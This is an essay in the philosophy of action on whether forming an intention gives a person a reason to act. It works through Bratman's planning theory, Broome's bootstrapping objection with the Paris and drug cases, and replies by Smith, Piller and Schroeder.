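# Can an intention give you a reason to act? The bootstrapping objection and the authority of adopted plans

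## Intentions, reasons and coherence

Philosophers of action use "intention" to mean a commitment to doing something, which settles the question of what to do and guides later planning. A decision is the conscious forming of an intention. Most people treat their own decisions as having some authority. Someone who has decided to catch the early train sets an alarm, turns down a late dinner, and does not reconsider the later train at midnight. The source of that authority is less clear, since deciding on the early train does not make it any faster or cheaper. Most philosophers who write on whether intending to do something can itself give a person a reason to do it say that it cannot. They rely on the bootstrapping objection, which holds that nobody can create a reason out of nothing just by making up her mind. They still have to explain why it seems a mistake to ignore one's own plans.

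Bruno Verbeek's *On the Normativity of Intentions* starts from an ordinary failure. Anna decides today to phone a colleague tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she does not phone. Something has gone wrong, at least in the sense that decisions usually lead to action and this one did not. Verbeek thinks that Anna may also be open to criticism. The criticism need not be moral, because if she had been planning something wicked, it would be good that she failed, but she would still have bungled her plan.

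Whether the criticism is fair depends on the details. If somebody physically kept Anna from the phone, she has an excuse. If she learned something overnight that made the call pointless, she had good grounds for dropping it. But the fault looks like hers if she already believed, when she decided to call, that her colleague was too ill to answer. It also looks like hers if she left her phone at home and made no arrangement to use another, or if she kept going back over the case for and against calling, with nothing new to consider, until the day was over.

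The simplest explanation, which Verbeek calls the naïve one, is that Anna gave herself a reason to phone by deciding to, and then ignored it. People do tend to feel at fault in such cases. According to Stanford News (2018), the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman holds that the self-blame people feel when their plans go awry reflects a need to keep those plans consistent, coherent and stable. Such feelings are weak evidence for the naïve explanation, because Anna could be right to blame herself for muddle or fickleness even if her decision had given her no reason to phone.

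### Planning agents

Most of this literature assumes Bratman's planning theory, which treats an intention as a distinct kind of mental state and explains it by what intentions about the future do for the people who have them. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) wrote "We are planning creatures" as an objection to the then-common view that an intention is only some combination of desires and beliefs. A person can have an intention about the future before taking any step towards carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book.

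In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do. Deliberation takes time and attention, and both may be short when the moment for action comes, so it helps to be able to think now and let the result govern what one does later. People also need to coordinate with each other and among their own activities, which is difficult if nobody can count on anything until it happens.

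Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial. It leaves open when to leave the hotel and how to get to the airport, and he needs to answer these questions because he has the plan. His other plans include meeting an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. The intention to fly determines what question he is answering and, together with his other plans, limits which answers he can consider, but he does not weigh it alongside speed and cost. Bratman therefore denies that prior intentions supply reasons in the basic way that desires and beliefs do, even though they shape what it is rational to decide.

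Desires, unlike intentions, can conflict without irrationality. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. Knowing this, it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

### The three demands

That contrast is an instance of the demand for consistency. In Bratman's terminology, a person's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them into a plan that is possible to carry out. They are strongly consistent if carrying out that plan is also compatible with her beliefs being true. Strong consistency is the kind that matters for coordination, because a plan has to work in the world as she believes it to be. Anna's intentions are not strongly consistent if she intends to speak to a colleague she believes is too ill to answer.

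The demand for consistency applies to what people intend, and they may not intend everything they try to do. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, each with a target to hit. He knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he cannot hit both. It is still sensible to try for each, since that raises his chance of hitting one. If he intended to hit target 1 and also intended to hit target 2, his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would be irrational. Since he plainly is not irrational, Bratman concludes that he does not have both intentions, even though he is trying for both targets.

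Means-end coherence is a demand to fill plans in. Roughly, a person who intends an end must also intend whatever she believes necessary to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a stricter statement. A person is incoherent if, at one and the same time, she

- intends an end,
- believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means at that time, and
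- does not intend that means.

Each qualification excludes a case. Someone can coherently intend to go to Alaska without intending to fly there if she thinks she can go by sea. A dentist who believes she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain need not intend the pain, because she expects to pull the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. She could not expect to pull it without intending to use her instruments. And a new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

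By this standard, leaving the phone at home does not show that Anna was incoherent. She may have assumed that there would be another phone nearby, or not thought about it at all. In either case, her attitudes were coherent and her fault was carelessness. She was incoherent if she still intended to call and believed that the call depended on her intending, at that moment, to take the phone, but did not intend to take it. Real cases of this incoherence may be rarer than the loose statement of the demand suggests.

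In his Pufendorf Lectures, Bratman (2016) classes consistency and means-end coherence as norms that apply to intentions at a time, and stability as a norm that applies over time. An intention that an agent reconsidered every hour would be useless for coordination and would save her no thinking. Not reconsidering is therefore the default, and to some extent it should remain so even when she learns something new.

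If Bratman comes to believe that he cannot do what he intended, he must think again. Less drastic discoveries also give him some cause to reconsider. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or hears on the way that a string quartet is also playing. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements he has built around the evening. If he would switch to the quartet after thinking it over, but the gain would be too small to make up for that time and disruption, it can be reasonable for him to go to the play, even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet had he been choosing from scratch.

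People seldom work this out in practice, because deliberating about whether to deliberate would use up the resources that planning is supposed to save. They rely instead on habits of reconsidering their plans or leaving them alone. Bratman judges these habits by their expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of rational desires, and he generally counts not reconsidering as reasonable when it comes from a reasonable habit. The fickle Anna fails this test because she had no new information, and a habit of reopening settled questions without cause would leave her unable to rely on any plan.

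### Reasons and their weights

None of the three demands concerns whether phoning the colleague was a good idea, which depends on what reasons Anna had. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* contrasts it with a motivating reason, the reason for which somebody in fact acts. A decision can help to explain why a person did something, but philosophers dispute whether it can also count in favour of her doing it.

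A person can have a normative reason without knowing it. Parfit (2001) describes a dangerous treatment that would save your life, though you do not know that it would. Taking it would be irrational, but it is what you have most reason to do. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, describes the reverse case, in which a doctor convinces him that a drug will cure him when in fact it will kill him. Taking the drug would make sense given what he has to go on, but there is no reason for him to take it. Cullity admits that ordinary usage does not require us to reserve the word "reason" for the real facts in this way. He defends doing so on the ground that, when he and his doctor deliberate, they want to know what the drug will really do.

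Reasons differ in weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother, which is a reason to go, but she would get more rest at home, which is a reason to stay. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the rest. Adding weights together takes care, because reasons that sound separate may get their force from the same fact. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, imagines having three reasons to drive his wife to hospital: she has gone into labour, the hospital is a safe place to give birth, and she is relying on him for transport. It would be a mistake to add these together, since they all get their force from the fact that driving her there is the most convenient way of making sure she gives birth somewhere safe.

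Sufficient reason is enough reason to make an option permissible, even if other options are permissible too, while decisive reason is strong enough that one ought to act on it. Anna may well have had sufficient reason to phone her colleague and sufficient reason to write to him instead, with no decisive reason for either. These definitions are safer than the simplest ones, on which the reasons for an option are sufficient if no alternative has stronger support overall, and decisive if the option has the strongest support of all. Cullity doubts that weighing always works this way. A bike ride in the spring sunshine might be more enjoyable than an afternoon reading poetry in a hammock, yet there seems nothing wrong with choosing the hammock.

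### Coherence and responding to reasons

We can assess someone who has made a decision by asking whether her attitudes fit together, which many philosophers now call structural rationality, or whether she is responding correctly to her reasons, which they call substantive rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates incoherence with a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. An observer can see that she is incoherent without knowing whether she needs groceries. By contrast, nobody could say whether a stranger's intention to go to medical school is sensible without knowing what information she has about her chances and the costs. But if she also believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it, her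 incoherence is plain without that information, and would be just as plain if her goal were to become a plumber.

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that a person can respond poorly to her reasons and be incoherent at the same time. Their character Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. She gets no great pleasure from counting, it serves no other purpose, and she could be doing something better, so her intention is already a poor response to her reasons. She also knows that she cannot complete the count unless she keeps track of the number so far, but she cannot be bothered to do so. That seems to be a further failing. It can hardly be a failure to act on a good reason to keep track, because a pointless count gives her no such reason.

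Substantive rationality requires responding to the reasons that the evidence supports, which may differ from the reasons there really are. Daniel Fogal and Alex Worsnip use two versions of a well-known case in which a glass contains petrol but the drinker believes it contains gin and tonic. In the first, a barman has served it in response to an order, and it looks and smells right. Drinking it is disastrous but not irrational. In the second, the glass is sitting in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. Drinking it is now irrational, although the drinker's belief and intention cohere.

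Some philosophers think that assessing attitudes for coherence is the same as assessing how well they respond to reasons. Ralph Wedgwood treats every failure to respond to one's evidence as a kind of incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip find this implausible. Someone who honestly overestimates how strongly the evidence favours one candidate in an election has made a mistake, but her attitudes need not conflict. Benjamin Kiesewetter and others instead propose that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it guarantees that at least one of them is a poor response to one's reasons. Critics offer the counterexample of a shopping trip that is permissible but optional. The person's evidence supports the belief that the trip requires getting on her bike. Her reasons allow her to intend the trip, and they also seem to allow her not to intend to get on the bike. If so, she can be incoherent even though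 each of her attitudes is an acceptable response to her reasons. Niko Kolodny and Errol Lord reply that adopting the intention to shop changes her reasons concerning the bike. This reply cannot settle the matter by itself, because whether adopting an intention can change one's reasons is the question in dispute.

### Two thoughts that pull apart

Cullity presents the difficulty as two thoughts that are each hard to give up. The first is that decisions surely affect what it is rational to do. If a person has decided to do something and has not changed her mind, it can be irrational for her not to take suitable steps towards it, and this seems true even if she ought never to have made the decision. Yet it is hard to see how such a decision could be a reason to do what she decided.

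Cullity presses the point with a case in which even the agent thinks her decision is a bad one. She believes there is a decisive reason to stay away from Sunday's concert, because going will keep her from preparing properly for a meeting she has to chair on Monday. She decides to go anyway, so her intention is akratic, meaning that she formed it against her own judgement of what is best. Then she is too lazy to book a ticket before the concert sells out. He counts her as irrational both for deciding to go and for failing to follow through.

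Her failure to book a ticket is the puzzling part. By her own lights, a ticket would only have helped her do something she had decisive reason not to do. Without one, she will be at home on Sunday evening, where she thought she ought to be all along, free to prepare for the meeting. If she had never decided to go, nobody would have faulted her for not buying a ticket. Her decision has therefore changed what she can be criticised for, and it is hard to say how if it gave her no reason to go.

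## The bootstrapping argument

The bootstrapping objection is the main argument for denying that the decision to go to the concert gave any reason to buy a ticket. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, complains that philosophers often just recite it, or cite a few cases, without explaining why bootstrapping should be impossible. A fuller statement shows where the argument needs support:

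1. If intending to do something is in itself a reason to do it, then a person who forms the intention gains a reason she did not have before, even if nothing else has changed.
2. A reason with any weight at all can, in a close enough case, change what she ought to do.
3. So if intentions are in themselves reasons, a person can sometimes make it true that she ought to do something merely by deciding to do it.
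4. Nobody can do that.
5. So intentions are not in themselves reasons.

The words "in itself" and "nothing else has changed" exclude reasons that come from the side effects of deciding. If Anna tells her colleague that she will phone and he stays in to wait, she has a reason to phone, but it comes from his waiting. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which philosophers defend mainly by describing cases.

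As Smith points out, the bootstrapping objection is usually meant to rule out every reason that an intention might supply, even a weak one among many. Its defenders do not usually restrict it to wicked or badly formed intentions. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, names two groups of opponents of the objection. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think that an intention can give her a reason only as a tie-breaker, when she has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options.

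Applied to means, the objection is that a person could create a reason to do something she might otherwise have had no reason to do. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that creating reasons by an act of will conflicts with the way reasons guide deliberation. Someone who is deliberating wants to know which option her reasons support. A reason that exists only once she has chosen comes too late to help her decide, and she would have gained one whichever option she chose.

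### From Bratman to Broome

Bratman identified the problem in a 1981 paper, *Intention and Means-End Reasoning*, and called it "bootstrap rationality". He did not yet think it refuted the idea that intentions are reasons. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, reports that Bratman treated bootstrapping as a problem to contain and accepted some of it. Bratman's example was a choice between meeting Susan and meeting Kathy. He allowed that someone who should never have adopted an end could still be rational in taking the means to it. The rationality of an action would then not always depend on all the relevant considerations bearing on it. Bratman called the assumption that it always does "a dogma that cases of bootstrap rationality force us to reject".

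Cullity remarks that, in his own terms, the problem concerns reasons, although Bratman's name for it mentions rationality. The difference affects how we interpret what Bratman accepted in 1981. He might have meant only that a person who keeps a bad end is irrational if she neglects the means, as the concertgoer seems to be. Piller takes him to have meant something stronger, that even an irrational intention can tip the balance of reasons. The bootstrapping objection applies only to the stronger claim.

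In his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman used cases of this kind against the idea that intentions provide reasons. He replaced Susan and Kathy with an example about what the American politician Walter Mondale should do in a debate. Much later he restated the core of the argument in a passage that Smith quotes. Suppose that my stable best judgement favours one end, F, over another, E, and that I akratically decide on E anyway. If intending E always gave me a further reason to take the means to E, I would have that reason even here, and it might be enough to favour the means to E over the means to F. Bratman finds this odd, because by my own lights the intention is ill-advised, and I have no evident ground for counting it as a consideration in its own favour.

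The concert example fits this pattern, where E is hearing the concert and F is preparing for Monday's meeting. If intentions were reasons, the concertgoer could count her weak-willed intention to go as a reason to buy a ticket. If the merits of the two evenings had been closer, her decision might even have made it true that she ought to buy one, although she still thought she ought to stay at home.

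In his 2001 essay *Are Intentions Reasons?*, John Broome turned the argument into a general objection. Verbeek reports in *On the Normativity of Intentions* that Broome named the objection in Bratman's honour. According to Smith, Bratman does not endorse a general ban on bootstrapping, and he has since argued that reasons to govern one's own life can sometimes support taking the means to an intended end.

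In one of Broome's cases, a person who is neither weak-willed nor mistaken has no reason for or against doing something, and happens to decide to do it. If intentions are reasons, she now has one reason to do it and none against, so she ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that just deciding could have this effect. The case bears directly on the tie-breaking view because nothing but the decision favours either side.

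Verbeek doubts that this is the best example, and says that most authors use evil intentions instead. In his own example, a man intends to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance. If intentions are reasons, the man has a new reason to poison his uncle, yet there seems to be no reason to do it.

Neither case is decisive. When nothing favours either option, it is not obviously absurd that picking one gives a person some reason to do it. In the uncle case, a defender of intention-based reasons can say that the man does have a new reason, but one so heavily outweighed that nobody would notice it. The defender agrees that he ought not to carry out the poisoning, and our horror at it may reflect only our certainty of that. The objection is harder to resist when the supposed reason changes what the person ought to do.

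### The Paris case

Broome gives a case of that kind, which both Piller and Smith quote. Suppose you are wondering whether to visit Paris. There are reasons on both sides, and they weigh slightly against going, but you miscalculate and decide to go. Soon afterwards you discover the mistake, having invested nothing in the decision. If intentions were reasons, you would automatically have a reason not to change your mind, and if the balance against going had been slight enough, you should stick to your decision. Broome thinks that you plainly should change your mind, because what you should do depends only on the reasons you had before you decided. Your intention, he writes, "does not count one whit in favour of going".

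The details rule out other reasons you might have to keep to the plan. If you had bought a nonrefundable ticket, or if a friend had arranged to meet you there, going might now be the better choice. But you have spent nothing, and the only thing that has changed since before you decided is that you now have the intention. Your mistake was honest, so this case, unlike Bratman's, does not rely on weakness of will.

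Numbers make the reversal easier to follow. Say that the reasons for going weigh 9 and the reasons against weigh 10. Before deciding, you ought to stay at home. If the intention to go adds 2, the reasons for going now weigh 11, and you ought to go. Other figures give other results:

| Reasons for going | Reasons against | Weight of the intention | Before deciding | After deciding to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
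| 9 | 10 | 2 | ought to stay | ought to go |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | ought to stay | may do either |
| 9 | 10 | 0.5 | ought to stay | ought to stay |
| 9.8 | 10 | 0.5 | ought to stay | ought to go |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | ought to stay | ought to stay |

An intention worth 0.5 is too weak to reverse the original case, but it reverses one in which the reasons for going weigh 9.8. In general, let *f* be the weight of the reasons for an action, *a* the weight of the reasons against it, and *w* the weight of the intention. Before the decision, the person ought not to act if *f* is less than *a*. After it, she ought to act if *f* + *w* is greater than *a*. Both are true whenever

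0 < *a* − *f* < *w*,

that is, whenever the reasons for acting fall short by less than the weight of the intention. Making *w* smaller makes such cases rarer. It does not get rid of them unless *w* is zero, and then the intention is no reason at all.

The same example shows the problem from a deliberator's point of view. The reasons for going weigh 9, the reasons for staying weigh 10, and an intention adds 2. If you decide to go, the totals become 11 for going and 10 for staying. If you decide to stay, they become 9 and 12. Either way, you ought to do what you decided. The same holds whenever the difference between two options is smaller than the weight of an intention, so you could not end up with a plan that you ought not to carry out. Yet people take care over close decisions because they think they could choose wrongly and be left with the wrong plan.

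Real reasons do not have exact numerical weights, and simply adding them up can mislead, as it would with the three reasons for driving to the hospital. The argument does not need exact weights. It requires only that an intention contribute something of its own, and that it still do so when the other reasons are nearly balanced. Someone who holds that intentions give reasons could deny the second requirement, but would then have to explain why an intention stops counting exactly when it would make a difference.

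### The drug that does not cure

Suppose your mistake about Paris was to weigh the reasons for going at 11 when they weighed only 9. Once you decide to go, your intention adds 2, bringing the total to the 11 you had mistakenly estimated. Cullity bases a case on this kind of result, using the drug that he mistakenly believes will cure him.

At the start there is no reason to take the drug, because it will not cure him. Believing that it will cure him does not give him a reason, even if the belief is rational. If he then believes that there is a reason to take it, this second belief is false too. He then decides to take it. If decisions are reasons, his decision is now a reason to take the drug, even though the drug still will not cure him. His second belief has become true because he acted on it when it was false.

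In the original case the drug is lethal, so a defender can reply that the new reason is real but clearly outweighed. Cullity credits this reply to Schroeder. To answer it, Cullity supposes that the decision provides a reason of strength *s*, then varies the harm the drug does. In successive versions of the case, it causes debility, pain, discomfort and finally just irritation instead of death. At some point the reason not to take it is weaker than *s*.

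If *s* is 2 and the irritation counts 1 against taking the drug, the reasons stand at 0 for and 1 against before he decides, so he has decisive reason not to take it. But he falsely believes that he has decisive reason to take it, and he decides to do so. The reasons then stand at 2 for and 1 against, so he now does have decisive reason to take it.

It also works in reverse. Suppose he correctly believes that the drug will not cure him and that he has no reason to take it, but irrationally decides to take it. On the view Cullity is attacking, his decision is itself a reason to take the drug, so it makes his second belief false. This version is close to Bratman's because the person decides against his own judgment.

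Cullity acknowledges that the argument assumes *s* would exceed the reason against taking the drug if the drug were harmless enough. If *s* shrank as the drug became less harmful, it might never exceed that reason, and the belief about decisive reasons would never become true. He finds it hard to see why *s* would behave like that. A defender might suggest that decisions about serious matters carry more weight than decisions about trivial ones, but *s* would also have to stay below the reason against taking the drug, however small the harm became.

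### Two responses to the same reasons

Cullity also explains why such reversals are hard to accept. He argues that here the same reasons apply to the decision and the action. The drug's effects bear in the same way on whether to take it and on whether to decide to take it. The decision to take it was the wrong response to those effects, which also counted against taking it, so it is hard to see how having responded wrongly could count in favour of taking the drug. Similarly, a juror who has misjudged the evidence cannot reconsider the case and count her own verdict as further evidence against the accused.

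Cullity thinks the same difficulty arises when the decision is correct. Suppose the reasons for going to Paris weigh 10, the reasons against weigh 9, and you decide to go. Adding 2 for the intention does not change the verdict, so the result is not absurd. But your decision was a response to the merits of the trip, and responding to them correctly does not give the trip another merit. Cullity concentrates on wrong decisions because they make the problem most obvious.

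Bratman's akratic case and Broome's Paris case both involve a defective intention, and critics such as Smith and Piller reply that the defect may explain why the intention is not a reason. If Cullity is right that the same reasons apply to decisions and actions, the objection also applies to sound intentions. Piller mentions a related but separate worry about double counting. If the merits of Paris already count in favour of going, treating an intention based on them as a further reason seems to count them twice.

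The explanation depends on a close link between reasons to act and reasons to intend. Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, says that philosophers rarely question the assumption that a reason to do something is generally also a reason to intend to do it. She rejects even the weaker claim that this is normally so. Cullity also relies on the converse, that the reasons for a decision come from the merits of what the person is deciding to do.

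There are well-known cases in which you have a reason to intend to do something but no reason to do it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, an eccentric billionaire will pay you a million pounds at midnight if you now intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. The money gives you a reason to form the intention, but by tomorrow you will either have the money or have missed it, so you will have no reason to drink. Cullity excludes such cases from his claim. They limit his explanation, but they do little to support the view that intentions are reasons, because intending to drink the toxin does not seem to give you any reason to drink it.

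Intending to go to Paris could also have its own benefits. Piller suggests that you might like being the kind of person who can honestly say "See you in Paris!", whatever you think of the city. But he accepts that the natural reading of Broome's case leaves out such benefits.

Cullity has some reservations about the word "bootstrapping". The worry is that a wrong decision would make a different response, the action, no longer wrong. In his cases, the decision itself is still the wrong response to the reasons the person had when making it. Nobody in the dispute is worried that a decision could pull itself up by its own bootstraps, turning itself from a bad decision into a good one.

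### Bootstrapping and belief

Broome argues in the same way against the idea that beliefs are reasons for other beliefs. In an example that Piller quotes, a person's evidence falls slightly short of requiring her to believe that carbon dioxide emissions are harmful. She believes, without evidence, that carbon dioxide is poisonous, and she also believes that if it is poisonous, emissions of it are harmful. If these two beliefs were together a reason, they could make up the shortfall, and she would be required to conclude that emissions are harmful. As in the Paris case, an attitude that the person should not have had would decide a close case. Broome replies that she cannot add to her evidence just by believing something.

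Niko Kolodny raises a further worry, about people's beliefs about their own reasons. He calls it absurd that a person could have reason for an attitude merely because she believes she has conclusive reason for it. Cullity's drug case differs because the false belief becomes true only through a decision.

Epistemologists use "bootstrapping" for a different problem, also called the problem of easy knowledge, in which reasoning supports its own starting point. Suppose a driver has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. Each time she looks at it, she believes what it shows and notes that the reading matches the amount of petrol she believes is in the tank. After several readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She may be right, but she hasn't tested the gauge, because she assumed at every step that it was accurate.

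Piller and Smith both separate this problem from the one about intentions. The driver's mistake is circular reasoning, which has no effect on the gauge. Someone can decide to go to Paris without reasoning in a circle, or without reasoning at all. If intentions were reasons, that decision would change what the person ought to do, even if they never drew a conclusion from it.

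## Whether the argument covers all intentions

Most of the cases against intention-based reasons involve an intention that the person should not have had. The poisoner's intention is wicked, the concertgoer's is akratic, and the traveller who decides on Paris has miscalculated. Smith doubts that such cases can show anything about intentions in general. He finds four arguments behind the bootstrapping objection. In his view, the arguments from wickedness, akrasia and errors in deliberation all generalise from defective intentions to sound ones. The fourth relies on the thought that nobody can make something out of nothing, and he thinks it begs the question. He thinks we should suspend judgement about whether intentions are reasons when they are neither wicked nor akratic and come from reasonably good deliberation.

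### Wicked and akratic intentions

If intentions were reasons, anyone who intended to do something wrong would have a reason to do it, which can seem absurd. Smith replies that reasons to act wrongly are common. Suppose a gunman is shooting at people, and you could stop him by rushing at him, though you would probably die. Even if it is your duty to rush at him, you have a strong reason to run away. We admire people who do their duty in such cases largely because they had a strong reason not to.

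A defender of the objection can accept all this. The reason to run away comes from the value of your life, which does not depend on your decisions. The poisoner's supposed reason could come only from his decision, so the gunman case does not show that he has a reason.

Smith's other reply is harder to answer. He is willing to grant that a fanatic's intention to commit genocide is no reason to commit it, but it does not follow that an intention to help the global poor, formed after sound deliberation, is no reason to help them. He compares this objection to a familiar one against utilitarians, who hold that pleasure is valuable. The pleasure someone takes in genocide may seem to have no value, but few philosophers think that this alone refutes utilitarianism. A defender of the view that intentions give reasons can likewise make an exception for wicked intentions and still hold that an ordinary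 intention, such as to take a trip to Paris, gives a reason to act.

Smith treats akratic intentions in much the same way. We can't infer from the horrible noises of a damaged tuba that all tubas sound horrible. Likewise, if an akratic intention gives a person no reason to act, the best explanation is that it is akratic, so we learn little about the intentions of someone whose will is working properly.

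The defender's best answer is that the same merits bear on going to a concert and on deciding to go, so even a sound decision adds nothing to them. Smith says nobody has given an argument connecting defective intentions with sound ones, but this is one, and his tuba comparison does not answer it.

### Large mistakes and small ones

The traveller to Paris has made an honest mistake. Smith replies that even if the traveller's intention is a reason to go, discovering the mistake is a stronger reason to reopen the question. Reopening it means giving up the intention, along with any reason the intention supplied. The traveller then weighs the trip afresh, finds that the reasons are slightly against it, and stays at home. Smith can therefore agree with Broome that the traveller should change their mind, and still hold that intentions are reasons.

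This reply is incomplete. A reason to reopen the question is a reason against keeping the intention, and it has no bearing on the merits of Paris. Suppose you discover the mistake but stubbornly keep the intention. If the intention is a reason, you still have that reason, and it may still be strong enough that you ought to go. To avoid this result, Smith has to say that bad deliberation also deprives the intention of its force. He says so but doesn't settle how this happens, writing that such reasons are "outweighed or defeated, or whatever".

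Smith thinks that bad deliberation has this effect even when the person hasn't noticed it, and even when he has reached the right answer by luck. He imagines drunkenly deciding to go to France because he expects to become best friends with the singer Serge Gainsbourg and then a famous racing driver. The balance of reasons happens to favour going, because flights are cheap, he needs a holiday, and his friends will be there. Smith holds that he should drop the intention and think again when sober, and that until then he ought not to go. Thinking again is sensible advice, but a friend who knew about the flights could believe both that Smith had reasoned terribly and that he ought to go.

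Small errors are harder for Smith to deal with, because he does not think that every slip requires a person to start again. In his example, 51 per cent of the weight of a traveller's reasons is against going to France and 49 per cent is in favour. The traveller deliberates well, apart from a small error about one reason, and concludes that 50.1 per cent is in favour. He decides to go and never notices the error, so he discovers nothing that would give him a reason to reopen the question, and the error is too slight to require it. If his intention outweighs the two-point difference between the options, he ought to go, but only because he made the error.

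Smith accepts that this could be so. He says his opponents' only objection is a bare intuition, which someone with a different intuition may reject.

The case may also seem less absurd than the original one because someone who goes to France after a small, unnoticed slip is responding rationally to the reasons as they appeared to him. We can say this without supposing that he has gained a new reason. An adviser who had spotted the slip would have thought, before he decided, that he ought to stay at home. Since then he has only made the error and decided accordingly; he has booked nothing and told nobody. Yet if his intention is a strong enough reason, she must now think that he ought to go. That seems no easier to accept than the original result about Paris, although Smith could fairly answer that this objection relies on the same intuition.

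### Creating something from nothing

Broome also asks how anyone could create a reason out of nothing. Smith calls this the "wizardry" argument, and Piller explains what is wrong with it by distinguishing reasons from what he calls reason facts, which concern what sorts of consideration count for or against an action. If a glass of wine contains poison, that is a reason to leave it alone. Somebody who poisons the wine gives others this reason, but she does not create the rule that poison counts against drinking. Likewise, a person who makes a promise does not create the rule that promises count. If there is a rule that intentions count in favour of what one intends, somebody who decides to go to Paris only creates an intention to which that rule applies.

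Piller concludes that the objection has to be normative. It must show that treating intentions as reasons leads to implausible conclusions about what people ought to do, and it cannot rest on the metaphysical claim that something never comes from nothing. A defender of the objection can accept this, since the argument from the weights of reasons was already normative, but can no longer treat it as obvious that there is no rule about intentions.

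Smith asks which relations between a person and an action give her a reason to perform it. Having promised to do something gives her a reason to do it, but being able to afford it does not. The defender cannot group intending with being able to afford something just because intending is a state of mind, since other states of mind do seem to give people reasons. Someone who loves another person has a reason to treat him differently from people she does not love, even if he is not the ideal candidate for her love, and she loses that reason if she stops loving him. Someone who values counting blades of grass has some reason to count them, and other people have some reason to let her. Piller adds that if he had never become interested in philosophy, he would have had very little reason to read philosophical books.

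Smith leaves open how far intending resembles loving and valuing, though he expects to find many similarities. But people cannot usually come to love or value something just by deciding to, so they cannot use these attitudes to tip a close decision whenever they like. Valuing an activity also involves seeing something worthwhile in it, whereas the concertgoer intends to do what she thinks she should not. A defender of the objection might add that the reasons we associate with love or interest come from what usually accompanies them, such as a shared history or the enjoyment of reading.

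The comparison also fits badly with Smith's treatment of mistakes. A woman who fell in love partly because she overestimated a man's wit does not automatically lose her reason to treat him specially when she discovers her mistake. Yet Smith holds that when a traveller discovers that he overestimated Paris, any reason his intention gave him should no longer affect what he does. If intentions gave reasons the way love does, we would expect those reasons to survive the discovery of more of the mistakes that led to the intentions.

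### Irrationality in, no rationality out

Piller thinks that the objection, put in normative terms, amounts to a principle everybody should accept: if you put irrationality in, you do not get rationality out. He imagines a philosopher with a poor publication record who believes, against the evidence, that he is better than average. The philosopher infers that his luck must change, since better-than-average philosophers end up with better-than-average records. The inference may be faultless, but the conclusion is no more reasonable than the belief it started from.

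Piller agrees with Broome that the traveller should not go to Paris, because an irrational intention does not make it rational to do what one intends. But he denies that this shows anything about rational intentions, which we can still count as reasons.

One worry is that irrationality does not always cancel reasons. If you foolishly drink nothing all day, for no purpose, your thirst is still a reason to drink. Piller replies that a person should get rid of an irrational state. You get rid of thirst by drinking, but you get rid of a silly intention by dropping it without carrying it out.

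The defender's better answer is that some of the troublesome cases involve no irrationality. The patient who decides to take a useless and mildly irritating drug has good evidence, from his doctor, that it will cure him. If his decision could make it true that he ought to take it, the trouble would come from a false belief, not from irrationality. Smith's exclusions do not clearly cover this case either, since Smith says it is uncertain whether blameless false beliefs are grounds for reopening a decision.

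Piller could avoid the result by holding that all reasons depend on people's attitudes, a view he finds attractive but does not defend in this paper. On this view, the patient ought to take the drug as soon as he reasonably believes that it will cure him, so his decision does not reverse what he ought to do. The drawback is that he also ought to take the drug if it is lethal, as long as he has the same belief.

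### Reasons too weak to notice

A different strategy is to accept that even bad ends give people reasons, but to say that these reasons are very weak. In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder (2005) defends a principle he calls Schema Detach: if a person has an end, and some action is a necessary means to it, then there is a reason for her to perform that action. Joseph Raz rejects the principle because of cases like that of a man who aims to become the world's most prolific axe-murderer. There seems to be no reason for him to sharpen his axe.

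Schroeder distrusts judgements of this form. People usually talk about reasons to decide what to do, so someone who says "there is a reason to do it" suggests that the reason is worth considering. If the reason is too weak for that, the sentence will sound false even when it is true. His example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds plainly false. It sounds slightly less mad when he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less mad again when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you should give it no weight.

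Schroeder also suggests that what looks like no reason may be a very weak reason. If you see Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off, you have evidence that he stole it. That evidence is weaker if Tom has an identical twin. It is weaker still if there is a third identical sibling, so the twin can't have removed all of its weight. With enough siblings, it would have almost no weight. Schroeder proposes that the wickedness of an end may weaken a reason in the same way, so that the axe-murderer has a reason too weak for anyone to notice.

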